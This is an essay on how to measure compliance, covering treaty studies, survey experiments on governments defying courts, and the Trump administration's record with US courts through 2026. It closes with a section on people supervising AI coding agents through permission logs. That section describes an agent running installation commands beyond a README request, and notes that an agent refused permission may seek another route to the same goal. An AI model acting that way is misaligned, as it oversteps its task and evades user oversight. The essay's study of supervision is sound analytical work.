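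The bailout of Alstom, a French engineering company, may be an example of choosing easy cases. In 2003 France decided to rescue the company, which employed about 30,000 people in the country, without first consulting the European Commission as EU law required. The Commission, which can take governments to the EU's Court of Justice, declared that the plan would be illegal state aid. In May 2004, as the first round of support was ending, it approved a revised version. It never took the original plan to the court, so there was no ruling for France to comply with or violate.

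Carrubba and Gabel, who describe the case, say "one plausible explanation" is that the Commission feared France would ignore an adverse ruling. The Commission may also have preferred getting the plan changed to winning a judgment after France had spent the money, or it may have thought the revised plan was lawful. The court's record, which excludes this case, looks bold because the court ruled against member governments in about 80% of nearly a thousand cases between 1959 and 2000.

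Correcting a compliance rate requires knowing which kind of selection raised it. Researchers can look for breaches that nobody took to court if the rate is high because the cases were easy, but even a complete list of breaches would not help if it is high because the rules were easy to follow.

Suppose ten states would each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant without a treaty. If a treaty sets a limit of 98 tonnes per state and all ten cut their emissions to that level, the total cut is 20 tonnes. If the limit is 60 tonnes, and five states meet it exactly while the other five cut only to 75, the compliance rate falls from 100% to 50%, but the total cut rises to 325 tonnes. Raustiala argues more generally that low compliance need not mean a treaty is ineffective, and that high compliance may even be a sign of an ineffective treaty.

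Both kinds of selection can affect the same compliance record. Courts can also write easy rules, as the US Supreme Court did for school districts in *Brown II*. A researcher who found every breach of the resulting desegregation orders would still have to ask how many more Black children would have attended integrated schools under stricter orders.

Chayes and Chayes agreed that states write treaties to suit themselves, but thought that officials often discover or redefine their country's interests while negotiating. If so, a treaty that requires little by the time governments sign it may reflect a real change that the negotiations produced. Neither a compliance rate nor a comparison with conduct at signing would show this effect.

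### Does signing change what states do?

To measure how much a treaty changes its members' conduct, researchers must estimate what those members would have done without it. They have attempted this for Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). States that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports and interest. If a company owes money for foreign goods, for example, the government must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay. IMF members accept the obligation voluntarily and at different times, and cannot formally withdraw afterwards.

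Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that signing makes it more costly for a government to reverse its policy. The IMF rarely punishes violations, but traders and investors can take their business elsewhere if a government breaks a public legal promise. After controlling for economic conditions and other measurable differences between states, Simmons found that signing made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

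Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, and other states in 76%. But among the states that signed, the rate of restriction had already fallen from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF encouraged this by generally urging members to remove their restrictions before accepting the obligation.

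Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, researchers can learn little about whether it works by comparing the two groups. Researchers studying treaties can adjust for differences they have measured, such as economic growth, but they can't as easily adjust for a government's private enthusiasm for open markets.

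To deal with this, von Stein used each state's measured circumstances to estimate how likely it was to sign and how likely it was to restrict payments. Some states signed even though their circumstances made signing unlikely, which suggests they had an unmeasured motive. If those states also restricted payments less than their circumstances would predict, the same motive could explain both. The statistical model uses this pattern to separate the motive's effect from the treaty's.

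She found a strong overlap among signatories. With this adjustment, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points for states in their first year without them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect found by the standard method. In her view, Article VIII mainly screens states, because the effort of qualifying keeps out governments that would not comply.

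Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that intends to comply when it signs may later be tempted to break its promise, and concern for its reputation may then stop it. They also thought that states might remove restrictions before signing to be sure of keeping their promise, in which case the treaty's effect would include that earlier improvement. Von Stein had considered a similar explanation and doubted it, because states restricted payments more after signing than in the year they signed, and those that eventually signed had behaved better than the rest even long before.

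Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's method assumes that the unmeasured motives follow a particular bell-shaped pattern, which nobody can check. She had also included a variable marking the years after a state signed, and Simmons and Hopkins pointed out that the method cannot give reliable estimates when a variable identifies signatories perfectly, as this one did.

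They then ran von Stein's model without its adjustment for unmeasured motives. For states one year past their last restriction, the estimated effect rose only from about 13 points to 16, well short of the original 27. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a state's last restriction. This undermines von Stein's claim about selection, but it is also a problem for Simmons, because the original model's estimate fell to about 12 points when she and Hopkins used von Stein's treatment of time.

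They made their own estimate by matching each state that signed with a very similar one that did not. Each pair had to have the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They also included signs that a government favored open markets, such as whether it let capital move freely and belonged to GATT. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 states that signed. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a margin of error running from 4 to 43 points.

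Matching cannot adjust for motives that the data don't record, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. Their matched states were also unusual. In one matched sample, 66% of the states about to sign still had restrictions the year before, about twice the share among signatories in general. Since the IMF seldom let a state sign while it had restrictions, many of these governments probably had to remove them to qualify. Some of the 24 points may therefore reflect the conditions for signing rather than a fear of breaking a promise already made. The IMF would still have changed what those governments did, but not in the way Simmons proposed.

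Both sides estimate an effect of signing well below the 50-point gap between signatories and other states, so simply comparing how the two groups behave greatly exaggerates what signing achieves. Both also find some effect soon after a state removes its restrictions, but its size is uncertain, and von Stein's finding that it quickly disappears rests on a method with serious problems.

Changes of government offer another test, since new leaders may not share the views of those who signed. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, also used matching and examined shifts in power from right to left. Article VIII constrained governments less after such a shift, which suggests that some of the earlier compliance had depended on the previous government's preferences. But the article still had a significant effect, which is harder to attribute to enthusiasm at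 the time of signing because the new leaders had not chosen to sign.

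## Survey experiments on what defiance costs a government

Simmons thought that governments kept their promise under Article VIII partly because they would lose trade and investment by breaking it. Similarly, a government that loses in court may obey because it expects voters to punish a refusal. But researchers can rarely observe that punishment, because governments seldom defy judges who avoid provoking them. The few that do are unusual. They may have expected to get away with it, or cared so much about the policy that they accepted the damage. Their approval ratings afterwards are a poor guide to how much support a normally obedient government would lose by defying a court.

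Survey researchers invent cases of defiance, which lets them study reactions to rulings that a cautious court would never issue. They write a short scenario, randomly assign people to read different versions of it, and ask everyone the same questions. In one version the government defies a court, and in another no court is involved. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the average answers is probably due to the text. Researchers who study human supervision of AI systems similarly plant faults instead of waiting for them to occur.

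Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson report the largest set of such experiments in *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Cambridge University Press, 2025). They call a court effective if it can create political penalties for leaders who exceed their constitutional limits.

They explain the penalty in terms of information. Most people cannot easily tell whether a government has broken the constitution, and even those who can may not agree on when to protest. A court can solve both problems by telling everyone at once that the government has gone too far, but only if people believe the judges decide independently.

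### A vaccine released too early

In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was publicly available in Germany, the researchers asked Germans to imagine that the government would release one the following week without completing the final safety tests required by law. One group read nothing more. Another read that the Federal Constitutional Court had prohibited the release and that the government would go ahead anyway. A third read that the court had authorised the release.

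Everyone then said whether they supported the government's action, whether they thought it was a legitimate use of power, and whether they would get the vaccine. The researchers combined the answers into an acceptance scale from 0 to 1.

Acceptance of the plan averaged 0.49 among people who read nothing about the court, and was 0.08 lower among those who read about the defiance. The drop is about a third of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely answers vary. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 63% of the first group were more accepting than the average person in the second group.

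That drop reflects more than defiance, because the second group learned both that the court had ruled against the plan and that the government would ignore the ruling. A government that has just lost a case must choose between defying the ruling and backing down, so the relevant comparison is between those two options. Some respondents may also have taken the ruling as a hint that the vaccine was dangerous, which would have made them less willing to get it even if they cared nothing for the court.

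When the court approved the plan, average acceptance was 0.50, almost the same as when no court was involved. Driscoll and colleagues also found no sign in the other three countries that a court's approval made people more accepting of a policy. Bickel's defence of the dismissal in *Naim v. Naim* assumed that a ruling upholding Virginia's marriage ban would have given the ban valuable approval. These findings suggest that such approval may have little effect, at least on the public. But earlier research on this point is mixed, and Germans in a pandemic may not react as Americans would have in 1955.

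### Trusted and distrusted courts

In the summer of 2021, the team ran a second experiment in all four countries. About 2,000 people took part in each of the United States, Hungary and Poland. The German respondents came from a panel that had shrunk from 4,400 people to 1,334 by its fifth round.

In the scenario, a new coronavirus variant resisted existing vaccines, and the country's leader announced a month-long national lockdown with a night curfew and a ban on gatherings of more than five people. Some respondents read only this. Others also read that the country's highest constitutional court had allowed the lockdown, or that the court had blocked it and the leader had either defied the ruling or given up the plan.

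The researchers chose these countries because their courts differ in independence. Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, had gained control of appointments to the constitutional court and removed most tax and budget matters from the court's jurisdiction. Poland's Law and Justice party had packed its constitutional tribunal with loyal judges. The survey answers in the table show that the public in each country had noticed.

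| | United States | Germany | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that the court is independent in practice | 47% | 68% | 32% | 31% |
| Say the executive influences its rulings to a great or moderate extent | 38% | 35% | 70% | 67% |
| Think the court could probably stop a clearly unconstitutional policy | 72% | 81% | 43% | 41% |
| Think the people could probably stop one | 44% | 43% | 41% | 47% |
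| Effect of defying the court on acceptance of the lockdown | Lower | Lower | No clear change | No clear change |

People in the United States and Germany accepted the lockdown less when the leader defied a court to impose it than when no court was involved. In Hungary and Poland, the court's ruling made no clear difference.

The experiment randomized which scenario each person read but not which countries had independent courts, so the conclusion about independence depends on comparing two pairs of countries that differ in many other ways. For example, only 42% of the Hungarian respondents thought their country was a democracy, and people who have given up on the whole political system might not react to a ruling from any court.

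In the survey, large majorities in all four countries said that the court should be independent. This makes it less likely that Hungarians and Poles reacted little to the defiance because they don't value independent courts.

The Hungarian and Polish results are also a little surprising. When a court full of the government's own appointees rules against it, one might expect people to take the ruling especially seriously, since even friendly judges rejected the policy. Perhaps respondents distrusted the court too much to draw that conclusion. Or perhaps they found the scenario hard to believe, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they would react to a real ruling.

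### Whether supporters forgive defiance

In the American and German data, the penalty for defiance was largest among people who approved of the leader. This matters because a leader may not care about losing the approval of people who already oppose the government. People who disapproved of the leader hardly changed their view of the policy, perhaps because many had rejected it from the start. The penalty was also larger among people strongly committed to the rule of law.

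Driscoll and colleagues tested party loyalty more directly with a scenario about compulsory vaccination in the United States and Germany. People in both countries were willing to penalise leaders of their own party for defying a court.

Another experiment concerned abstract review, in which a court judges a law without waiting for a dispute between particular parties. The researchers ran it in Germany, Hungary and Poland, since the US Supreme Court decides only actual disputes. They varied the party of the politicians who brought the challenge, to see whether people would dismiss a ruling their opponents asked for. The challenger's party had a narrow influence, and the court's independence still mattered.

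An American experiment found almost the opposite. According to *Executives Strike Back*, people became more supportive of defying the Supreme Court after reading that a leader of their own party was offended by its recent decisions and threatening to ignore future ones. They were also more likely to vote for a candidate who had ignored a ruling that harmed their party.

The scenarios may explain much of the difference. In the lockdown experiment, the Court blocked a public health measure, and the text did not mention a loss for either party. In the American experiment, respondents read about a ruling that had hurt their own side, or about a leader who openly attacked the Court. If that explains the results, defiance could hurt a government in an ordinary case but help it in a bitterly partisan one. An average penalty across many scenarios would then be least reliable for the disputes in which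 a government is most tempted to defy the court.

### Ignored orders in Colombia

Colombians can ask a judge for quick protection of their constitutional rights through a procedure called the *tutela*. Officials often fail to carry out the resulting orders. *Public Reactions to Noncompliance with Judicial Orders* (Carlin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often this happens by tracking a set of these orders, and includes the estimate in three online survey experiments. *Scientific Protocol* (Staton, 2017), the plan for a survey of this kind, says the tracking research found "a significant degree of non-compliance".

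Carlin and colleagues found that people considered the rate of noncompliance highly unacceptable, and mitigating factors did not change that judgment. This is evidence against the worry that publicity about defiance could backfire by leading people to regard it as normal for officials to ignore judges and to lose faith in going to court.

Their reactions did depend on what they had expected. The same figure might shock someone who assumed that officials obey judges and reassure someone who had expected worse. If expectations work this way, a first refusal would hurt a government with a good record more than another refusal would hurt a habitually defiant one.

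Evidence from elections fits this idea. Driscoll and colleagues describe a study by Krehbiel of 207 elections in 74 countries, which found that governments lost votes after defying courts, but only in countries with a strong norm of compliance. A court that avoids rulings the government would defy may therefore help keep the public expecting governments to obey, so that defiance continues to lose votes. Its high compliance rate would exaggerate its current power but might also help preserve it.

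The Colombian research also shows that public disapproval may achieve little on its own. People strongly condemned the noncompliance when researchers told them about it, yet officials were still ignoring many orders. One likely reason is that few people hear about any single order, so an official who ignores it risks little.

### From disapproval to votes and obedience

Everyone in a survey experiment reads about the defiance, but many people pay little attention to politics. Suppose only a quarter of Germans had heard that the government was defying the court over the vaccine. If they reacted as people did in the experiment and the rest did not react, average acceptance would have fallen by 0.02 instead of 0.08.

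In these scenarios the leader also announces the defiance, whereas a real government may disguise it. *Legalistic Noncompliance*, an article on the second Trump administration, describes how the administration conceals resistance to court orders behind specious legal arguments, and suggests that this makes it less visible to the public. A survey about open refusal may therefore overstate how much disguised refusal would hurt a government.

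Even people who notice a government's defiance and disapprove of it may not change their vote. Driscoll and colleagues measured acceptance because people have to dislike an action before they will punish it, but they acknowledge that voters may be less likely to punish a government in practice than in theory. A voter who dislikes the defiance may dislike the opposition's economic policy more. Krehbiel's study is useful because it counts real votes, although a government that defies a court may be losing support for other reasons too.

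Surveys of the public cannot show whether a government would actually yield. That depends on how much the government wants the policy and what reaction it expects. A public penalty will not make leaders obey if they underestimate it, and Driscoll and colleagues note that leaders can misjudge the reaction and face an outcry they did not foresee.

### The same record at different costs

These experiments examine how defiance harms the government, rather than the court as in the threshold model. If the public punishes defiance more heavily, the government should be more likely to obey, and a court should be able to issue more demanding orders safely.

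Suppose one government would lose eight points of public support by defying a court, and another would lose two. Each loses ten cases and obeys every order, losing one point each time, so both have a compliance rate of 100%. If obeying an eleventh order would lower support by five points, the first government would still do better to obey, but the second would do better to refuse. No one could have detected this difference from the first ten cases.

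Court statistics may not show whether a government would lose public acceptance by defying a court, either. Germany's constitutional court receives more than 5,000 complaints a year from citizens, and Hungary's received fewer than 600 in 2021. Germany has between eight and nine times as many people, so the rates per person were roughly similar. Yet the lockdown experiment suggests that a government would have lost public acceptance by defying the German court but not by defying the Hungarian one. Hungary's government had little need to defy its court because the judges mostly upheld its pandemic policies.

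The penalty for defying a court can also change while the court's past compliance record stays the same. In the Niskanen Center's *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, a podcast interview with Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson, host Matt Grossmann asks whether Americans' faith in the courts will weaken if they come to see them as just another partisan institution. If it does, a president will face a smaller penalty for defiance.

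## Presidential compliance with the US Supreme Court, 2025–2026

In early 2025 many American lawyers feared that Donald Trump would openly defy the Supreme Court. Researchers usually have to study such defiance through hypothetical cases, and this would have been a real one. Officials in his second administration attacked federal judges and evaded some lower-court orders. But by July 2026 the administration had lost several major Supreme Court cases and had not openly refused to obey any of the rulings. Commentators still disagree about whether this shows that the Court is powerful or that it avoided the orders Trump was most likely to refuse.

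### Rulings the administration obeyed

In *The Powerful, Resilient, Independent Supreme Court*, a July 2026 essay for the newsletter Executive Functions, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith argues that the Court is powerful. He calls the administration's compliance "remarkable" because Trump had little respect for courts and the justices had only words to stop him.

The National Guard deployments are probably the best example in Goldsmith's *The Federal Court Snapback* (2026). Trump had deployed troops in several cities, and in August 2025 he said, "I have the right to do anything I want to do." Four months later the Supreme Court refused to lift a lower court's order against the deployment in Chicago. According to Goldsmith, the Court's reasoning led the administration to withdraw the Guard from Oregon and California as well as Illinois. The case concerned only Illinois, so officials gave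 up more than the order required.

In February 2026 the Court struck down the sweeping tariffs Trump had imposed under an economic emergency law. He was furious, but the administration complied. In the spring of 2025 the Court had also stopped the administration from deporting people without any legal process under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law. At the end of the 2025–26 term, it ruled against Trump on birthright citizenship and on his attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Goldsmith agrees with Will Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, that it is hard to think of another court with three of a president's appointees that ruled against him so often in one term on things he cared about.

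Goldsmith also attaches great importance to a promise that Solicitor General John Sauer, the government's chief lawyer at the Court, made during argument in *Trump v. CASA* in May 2025. Sauer said several times that the administration considered itself bound by the Court's precedents as well as its judgments, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported. The Court's opinion in June recorded the pledge, which went beyond compliance in the narrow sense because it also covered disputes the Court had not decided. Neither Sauer nor the justices said whether the law required this respect or it was merely prudent.

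Goldsmith, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), argues that the limits *CASA* placed on lower courts weakened those courts against the president but left the Supreme Court's authority intact. That may be right, but it means the justices obtained a promise about their own rulings while reducing the number of other judges' orders that the administration had to obey.

Some of the administration's defeats also required little of it. Lower courts had blocked the birthright citizenship order from the start, so officials could obey the final ruling by continuing not to enforce the order. Cook had stayed in her post while her case was pending. The administration had no order to carry out in the case about mail-in ballots that arrive after election day, which commentators count as a loss for Trump, because the Republican National Committee was challenging a state's law. The rulings on tariffs,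 the National Guard and the Alien Enemies Act are much better evidence, because officials had to stop doing things the president wanted.

Even the tariff ruling required less than it seemed to. In the Washington Post article *Trump keeps losing in court*, Jouvenal (2026) reports that Trump used other legal authorities to put new tariffs on about sixty countries. If those laws allow the new tariffs, he has not defied the Court. But a researcher who recorded the case as full compliance would miss how much of the policy had survived.

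### Reasons for holding back

Goldsmith thinks the justices got their way by temporizing, or delaying a decision to gain some advantage, rather than by simply ruling as they liked. He describes the strategy this way: "Go slow, pick battles carefully, give the president the wins he 'deserves'". By "deserves" he means wins that follow from the majority's own view of the law. The Court could then build trust, wait out the first rush of executive actions, and resist when the president crossed an important line. Goldsmith thinks more aggressive early rulings might have provoked defiance, though he says nobody can know for sure.

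A court with a high threshold for ruling would behave much the same way, so if Goldsmith is right about the strategy, the record is weaker evidence for his claim about power.

Goldsmith distinguishes this strategy from giving in. In April 2025 the journalist Adam Liptak suggested that the Court was issuing narrow rulings partly to avoid a showdown. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Supreme Court Is Not Cowering Before Trump on the Shadow Docket*, Goldsmith replied that judges who must decide quickly, with little briefing, have good reason to say little. His later Harvard Law Review essay, *Interim Orders, the Presidency, and Judicial Supremacy*, examines eighteen emergency rulings from the administration's first seven months. The administration won the vast majority, but Goldsmith concludes that the evidence does not show the Court appeasing a president who breaks the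 law.

Sunstein makes a more general argument for judicial silence. He asks readers to assume that the executive is doing an unusual number of legally doubtful things, that it may not follow court orders, and that a large part of the country would side with the president in a conflict. Such a court, he argues, has an unusually strong reason to use Bickel's passive virtues, or at least to decide cases on narrow grounds. Doing so avoids mistakes, protects the court, and may leave room for a later confrontation. Sunstein offers this only as a possible account of what some justices are doing, and he takes seriously the objection that a court should speak out when it sees the executive defying the law.

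Stephen Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks this kind of caution is dangerous even if it is the justices' real motive. He discussed the idea that they were picking their battles in *Bonus 165* (Vladeck 2025), just after the Court had granted the Justice Department's sixteenth emergency request in a row. He thought a court might defuse a crisis by letting a president win one dispute, but this administration had won many in quick succession, and its wins were seriously harming migrants, federal workers and people who relied on government grants. Above all, he expected the administration to respond to each win by going further, including by defying more lower-court orders.

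Three months later, Vladeck (2025) argued in *Bonus 186* that in its 2024–25 term the Court "pushed back only when its mandates were on the line". His main example was the Alien Enemies Act cases. His argument fits the early record better than the later National Guard and tariff rulings, which restrained the president in disputes where he had not disobeyed the Supreme Court.

The justices may also have held back because they agreed with Trump. Dorf, in *Is the Roberts Court Hyperopic or Willfully Blind?* (2026), counts five major losses for the administration in the 2025–26 term and notes that each depended on liberal justices' votes. Four of the six Republican appointees thought the birthright citizenship order was valid in at least some applications, and only two voted to protect Cook. The conservative majority also let Trump end protection from deportation for Haitians and gave him power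 to remove the heads of nearly all independent agencies. Those decisions advanced legal positions many conservatives had held for years, so fear of defiance isn't needed to explain them.

Goldsmith already allows for much of this when he refers to deserved wins. He and Dorf disagree more about whether the Court's view of the law is good than about whether it helped the president. But when the Court agrees with the president, he has no adverse ruling to obey, so agreement can distort the compliance record as much as the Court's fear of defiance can.

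The dispute over the White House ballroom is a recent example of the Court giving Trump no order to comply with. Trump had demolished the East Wing to build the ballroom, and the National Trust for Historic Preservation sued. On 31 August 2026 the Court let construction continue by five votes to four. Axios' *Supreme Court allows Trump's ballroom construction to proceed* (2026) reports that the Court did "not pass upon the legality" of the project and found only that the Trust probably lacked standing to sue. Chief Justice Roberts dissented along with the three liberal justices. He thought the project was likely unlawful because Congress had not approved it, according to OPB's *Supreme Court lets White House continue construction on Trump's $400 million ballroom* (2026).

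Lawfare, a legal affairs site, treats the ruling as an example of judges using standing to avoid a controversial question. Vladeck told Michigan Public in *Why the Supreme Court's ballroom ruling could matter beyond the ballroom* (2026) that the Court was making it harder to challenge presidents who spend money Congress has not appropriated.

Roberts's vote in the ballroom case counts against the view that he is directing a strategy of avoidance, because he was willing to have the conflict. Noah Feldman, another Harvard law professor, had made roughly that argument in 2025, according to a critical article in Balls & Strikes, saying that Roberts was avoiding conflicts that might lead Trump to ignore an order. The five justices who outvoted Roberts may sincerely have thought that the Trust had no right to sue.

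### Courts that cannot choose their cases

District judges have much less freedom than the justices to avoid a case, and by May 2026 plaintiffs had filed more than seven hundred suits over the White House's policies. If the justices' avoidance of cases explains some of the administration's compliance with the Supreme Court, one would expect the administration to comply less often with district judges.

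*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) describes an Associated Press review of the second Trump administration's first fifteen months. District judges found that the administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits, or about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. If officials obeyed in all the others, the compliance rate was about 88%. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in the full term of any other recent administration.

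Officials often disguised their resistance. Judge William Smith barred the Department of Homeland Security from requiring states to cooperate on immigration to get disaster relief money. The department kept the condition on some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overturned his order. Smith called this "ham-handed" and found that officials were flouting the order. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), a running study of such cases, quotes a judge who called an official letter about food benefits "carefully crafted to feign compliance". The study's list of noncompliance cases grew from 16 in mid-September 2025 to 26 by 20 November.

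The comparison with the Supreme Court supports the selection argument, but several other differences could explain the gap:

- Officials may simply fear the Supreme Court more, because it has the last word and its rulings get more attention. In that case the better record reflects real power.
- District judges often give detailed instructions with short deadlines, such as paying a grant or releasing a detainee by a certain day. The Supreme Court more often decides whether such an order may stand, which leaves officials fewer ways to fall short.
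- Some of the district judges may have been wrong about the law. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or both. Will Chamberlain, a lawyer at a conservative advocacy group, says officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". A later reversal does not turn disobedience into obedience, but officials may be readier to resist an order they expect to overturn.
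- The count depends on judges formally finding a violation. In four more cases they criticised the government's response without clearly doing so.

The compliance records of the district courts and the Supreme Court also affect each other, because the Supreme Court sometimes pauses a district court order that officials are already disobeying. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected to this in a June 2025 dissent, writing that "this is not the first time the Court closes its eyes to noncompliance". Some of the defiance in the district courts' record might therefore have appeared in the Supreme Court's if the justices had upheld the orders.

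Immigration cases give a more recent count but a less useful denominator. In a habeas case, a detainee asks a judge to decide whether the government is holding them lawfully. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) reported on 7 December 2026 that judges had documented the government failing to follow orders in 1,444 immigration habeas cases since January 2025, up from 300 in Lawfare's April list.

Part of the increase comes from a better search. Pompilio explains in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* that Lawfare used an AI model to write programs that searched court dockets across the country, and that people then checked each case. The count includes some trivial lapses and records each case only once, however many orders officials broke. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*, failures to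 file documents on time were the largest group in an earlier set of more than three hundred cases. As Chayes and Chayes would expect, some of these lapses probably reflect overworked lawyers rather than deliberate defiance.

The Habeas Dockets project listed 72,434 such cases in August 2026. Lawfare's count is about 2% of that, but the two figures come from different dates, and judges had not necessarily issued an order in every case. A review in New Jersey, where a judge made the government report its own violations, has a much clearer denominator. It found 52 violations across 547 cases, or nearly ten per hundred. New Jersey may be unusual, and a single case can contain several violations. Still, the difference suggests that outsiders searching dockets miss many violations.

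### Injunctions the government left alone

The government also chooses which disputes reach the Supreme Court. The justices must rule on every emergency application, but the solicitor general decides when to file one. By late September 2026 the administration had filed 41 applications, more than the Biden, Obama and George W. Bush administrations combined (Walker, 2026, *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush*). *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (Bannon, 2026) found that the Court had sided with the administration in 80% of its emergency rulings.

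Goldsmith thinks critics misread this figure. The solicitor general applies to the Supreme Court for emergency relief when he expects to win, so his success rate is weak evidence of how the Court would treat a typical policy. He had not applied in well over a hundred cases in which lower courts had blocked government actions. Goldsmith also says the administration has lost about as often as it has won in the cases the justices chose to decide in full.

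Executive Functions' *Nonsense and Sense About Supreme Court Interim Orders* makes a related complaint about a newspaper column that cited a 94.3% loss rate for the administration in district courts over less than two months. Selection affects that number too, because plaintiffs choose which policies to challenge and often have some choice about where to sue.

Goldsmith goes further and treats the applications the solicitor general has not filed as evidence of the Court's "invisible influence". On his account, the solicitor general does not ask the Court to lift most of the district judges' injunctions because he knows the justices would refuse, so their expected response helps keep the injunctions in force. This resembles advance obedience, and if Goldsmith is right, a measure based only on the Court's own orders understates its power.

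His explanation is plausible for important policies, which the administration had strong reason to defend. But the solicitor general might leave an injunction alone for other reasons. The policy may matter little, an appeals court may already have suspended the order, or the injunction may protect only a few plaintiffs. Officials may also have found another way to get what they wanted. Internal advice explaining why the solicitor general did not apply would help distinguish these possibilities.

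It would also help to know whether officials obeyed the injunctions that the government did not take to the Supreme Court, but the Associated Press figures do not separate these from the ones it did. If officials violated them at the same rate of one in eight, the Court would still have hidden influence, but less than the number of unchallenged injunctions suggests.

Goldsmith discounts the government's 80% success rate because its lawyers chose the applications. The government's perfect compliance record, which he praises, should be discounted for the same reason, because the justices chose which rulings to make. Vladeck (2026), in *Bonus 236*, similarly criticizes the Court's defenders for looking at the numerator and ignoring the denominator. He instead cites the number of argued cases in which the six Republican appointees outvoted the three Democratic ones, which rose from six in the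 previous term to thirteen in 2025–26. That is better evidence of ideological division than of avoidance. A more useful denominator would include every serious challenge to the administration that the justices could have decided.

### Whether caution buys obedience

Goldsmith says the Court's strategy has "preserved and possibly enhanced" its authority over the president. Caution enhanced that authority only if it made the president more willing to obey demanding orders than he would have been if the justices had confronted him from the start. His obedience in 2026 doesn't prove this by itself, because he might have obeyed the same orders in 2025.

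The order of events gives the claim some support. The administration won most of its early emergency requests, then obeyed the rulings on the National Guard and tariffs. But it also obeyed the Alien Enemies Act order, which came in the first few months, before the justices had built up much trust. However, Just Security's *The Supreme Court's Next 100 Days*, from spring 2025, described mounting evidence that the administration was trying to resist the Court's first rulings on that law and on Abrego Garcia's return.

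The same article describes an earlier period when the Court asserted its authority and then made little use of it. Between 2004 and 2008 the justices ruled three times that courts had a role in protecting prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. They did not fully review another Guantánamo case in the next seventeen years, despite having left basic constitutional questions open. A court can preserve its authority this way for a long time without anyone learning whether the government would obey a more demanding order.

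The most direct refutation would be for Trump to openly refuse to obey a Supreme Court judgment on something he cared about, after all the wins the Court had given him. Less dramatic outcomes could also count against the claim. If the justices kept avoiding the hardest questions for the rest of his term, compliance with their rulings might stay perfect, but they would never have used any obedience their caution had secured. And if officials violated more lower-court orders after each Supreme Court win, as Vladeck predicts, any gain for the Supreme Court would have come by weakening the other federal courts.

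Defenders of caution should say in advance which of these outcomes would change their minds. Otherwise they can say the strategy worked if the president obeys, and that the Court should have been more careful if he defies it.

Events since July 2026 have given Vladeck's side more evidence, although these accounts describe no open refusal to obey a Supreme Court judgment. In August Judge Indira Talwani found that the administration had violated her order against new restrictions on mail-in ballots, and Raw Story's *Judge busts Trump admin violating her order* (2026) reports that officials had made contradictory claims to different courts. In October the government had promised to notify a judge before starting work on a Washington golf course, but it gave notice abruptly and bulldozed 400 trees over a holiday weekend. Jouvenal says these tactics exploit judges' slow pace, their preference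 for narrow rulings and their usual assumption that the government is being honest. If so, some of the habits that help a court avoid defiance also make it easier for a president to get what he wants while still obeying its judgments.

The justices have recently taken two cases that may provide a better test. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, reports that on 29 September they let the administration resume deporting people to countries other than their own, without explaining why, but scheduled full argument for 9 December. Two days later they agreed to decide whether a federal statute lets the government deny bond hearings to immigrants who have lived in the country for years, but not whether the Constitution does. Vladeck thinks the omission could mean that they expect to rule against the government on the statute, or that they want to rule in the government's favor without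 facing the constitutional question yet.

If the Court rules for the government in both cases, neither will show whether the Court's caution has made Trump more obedient. A ruling against him would be more informative, especially if it required officials to bring back people they had already deported. Officials took eight weeks to return Abrego Garcia in 2025. If they promptly obeyed a similar but broader order in 2027, that would be some of the best evidence yet that the Court had become more powerful.

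## Usage records and experiments on people supervising AI agents

Commentators on the US Supreme Court have to guess how many disputes the justices could have decided. Companies that make AI agents have much better records, because their software can log each request for permission and the user's answer. But the log contains the same "yes" whether a supervisor missed a fault or checked carefully and found nothing wrong.

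Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents. Much of the evidence on supervision comes from coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. One such agent is Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software for its user.

A user can control an agent before, during or after its work. Under manual approval, Claude Code needs the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's agent Codex lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Users can also interrupt an agent while it works. In an example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent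 started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. After the agent finishes, a user can point out a mistake, undo the work, or report that a supposed fix has failed.

If the user refuses permission, the software does not run the action, though the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. Researchers would therefore learn very little from counting how many refusals take effect, and more from measuring how often people refuse when they should.

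### Approvals and interruptions in real use

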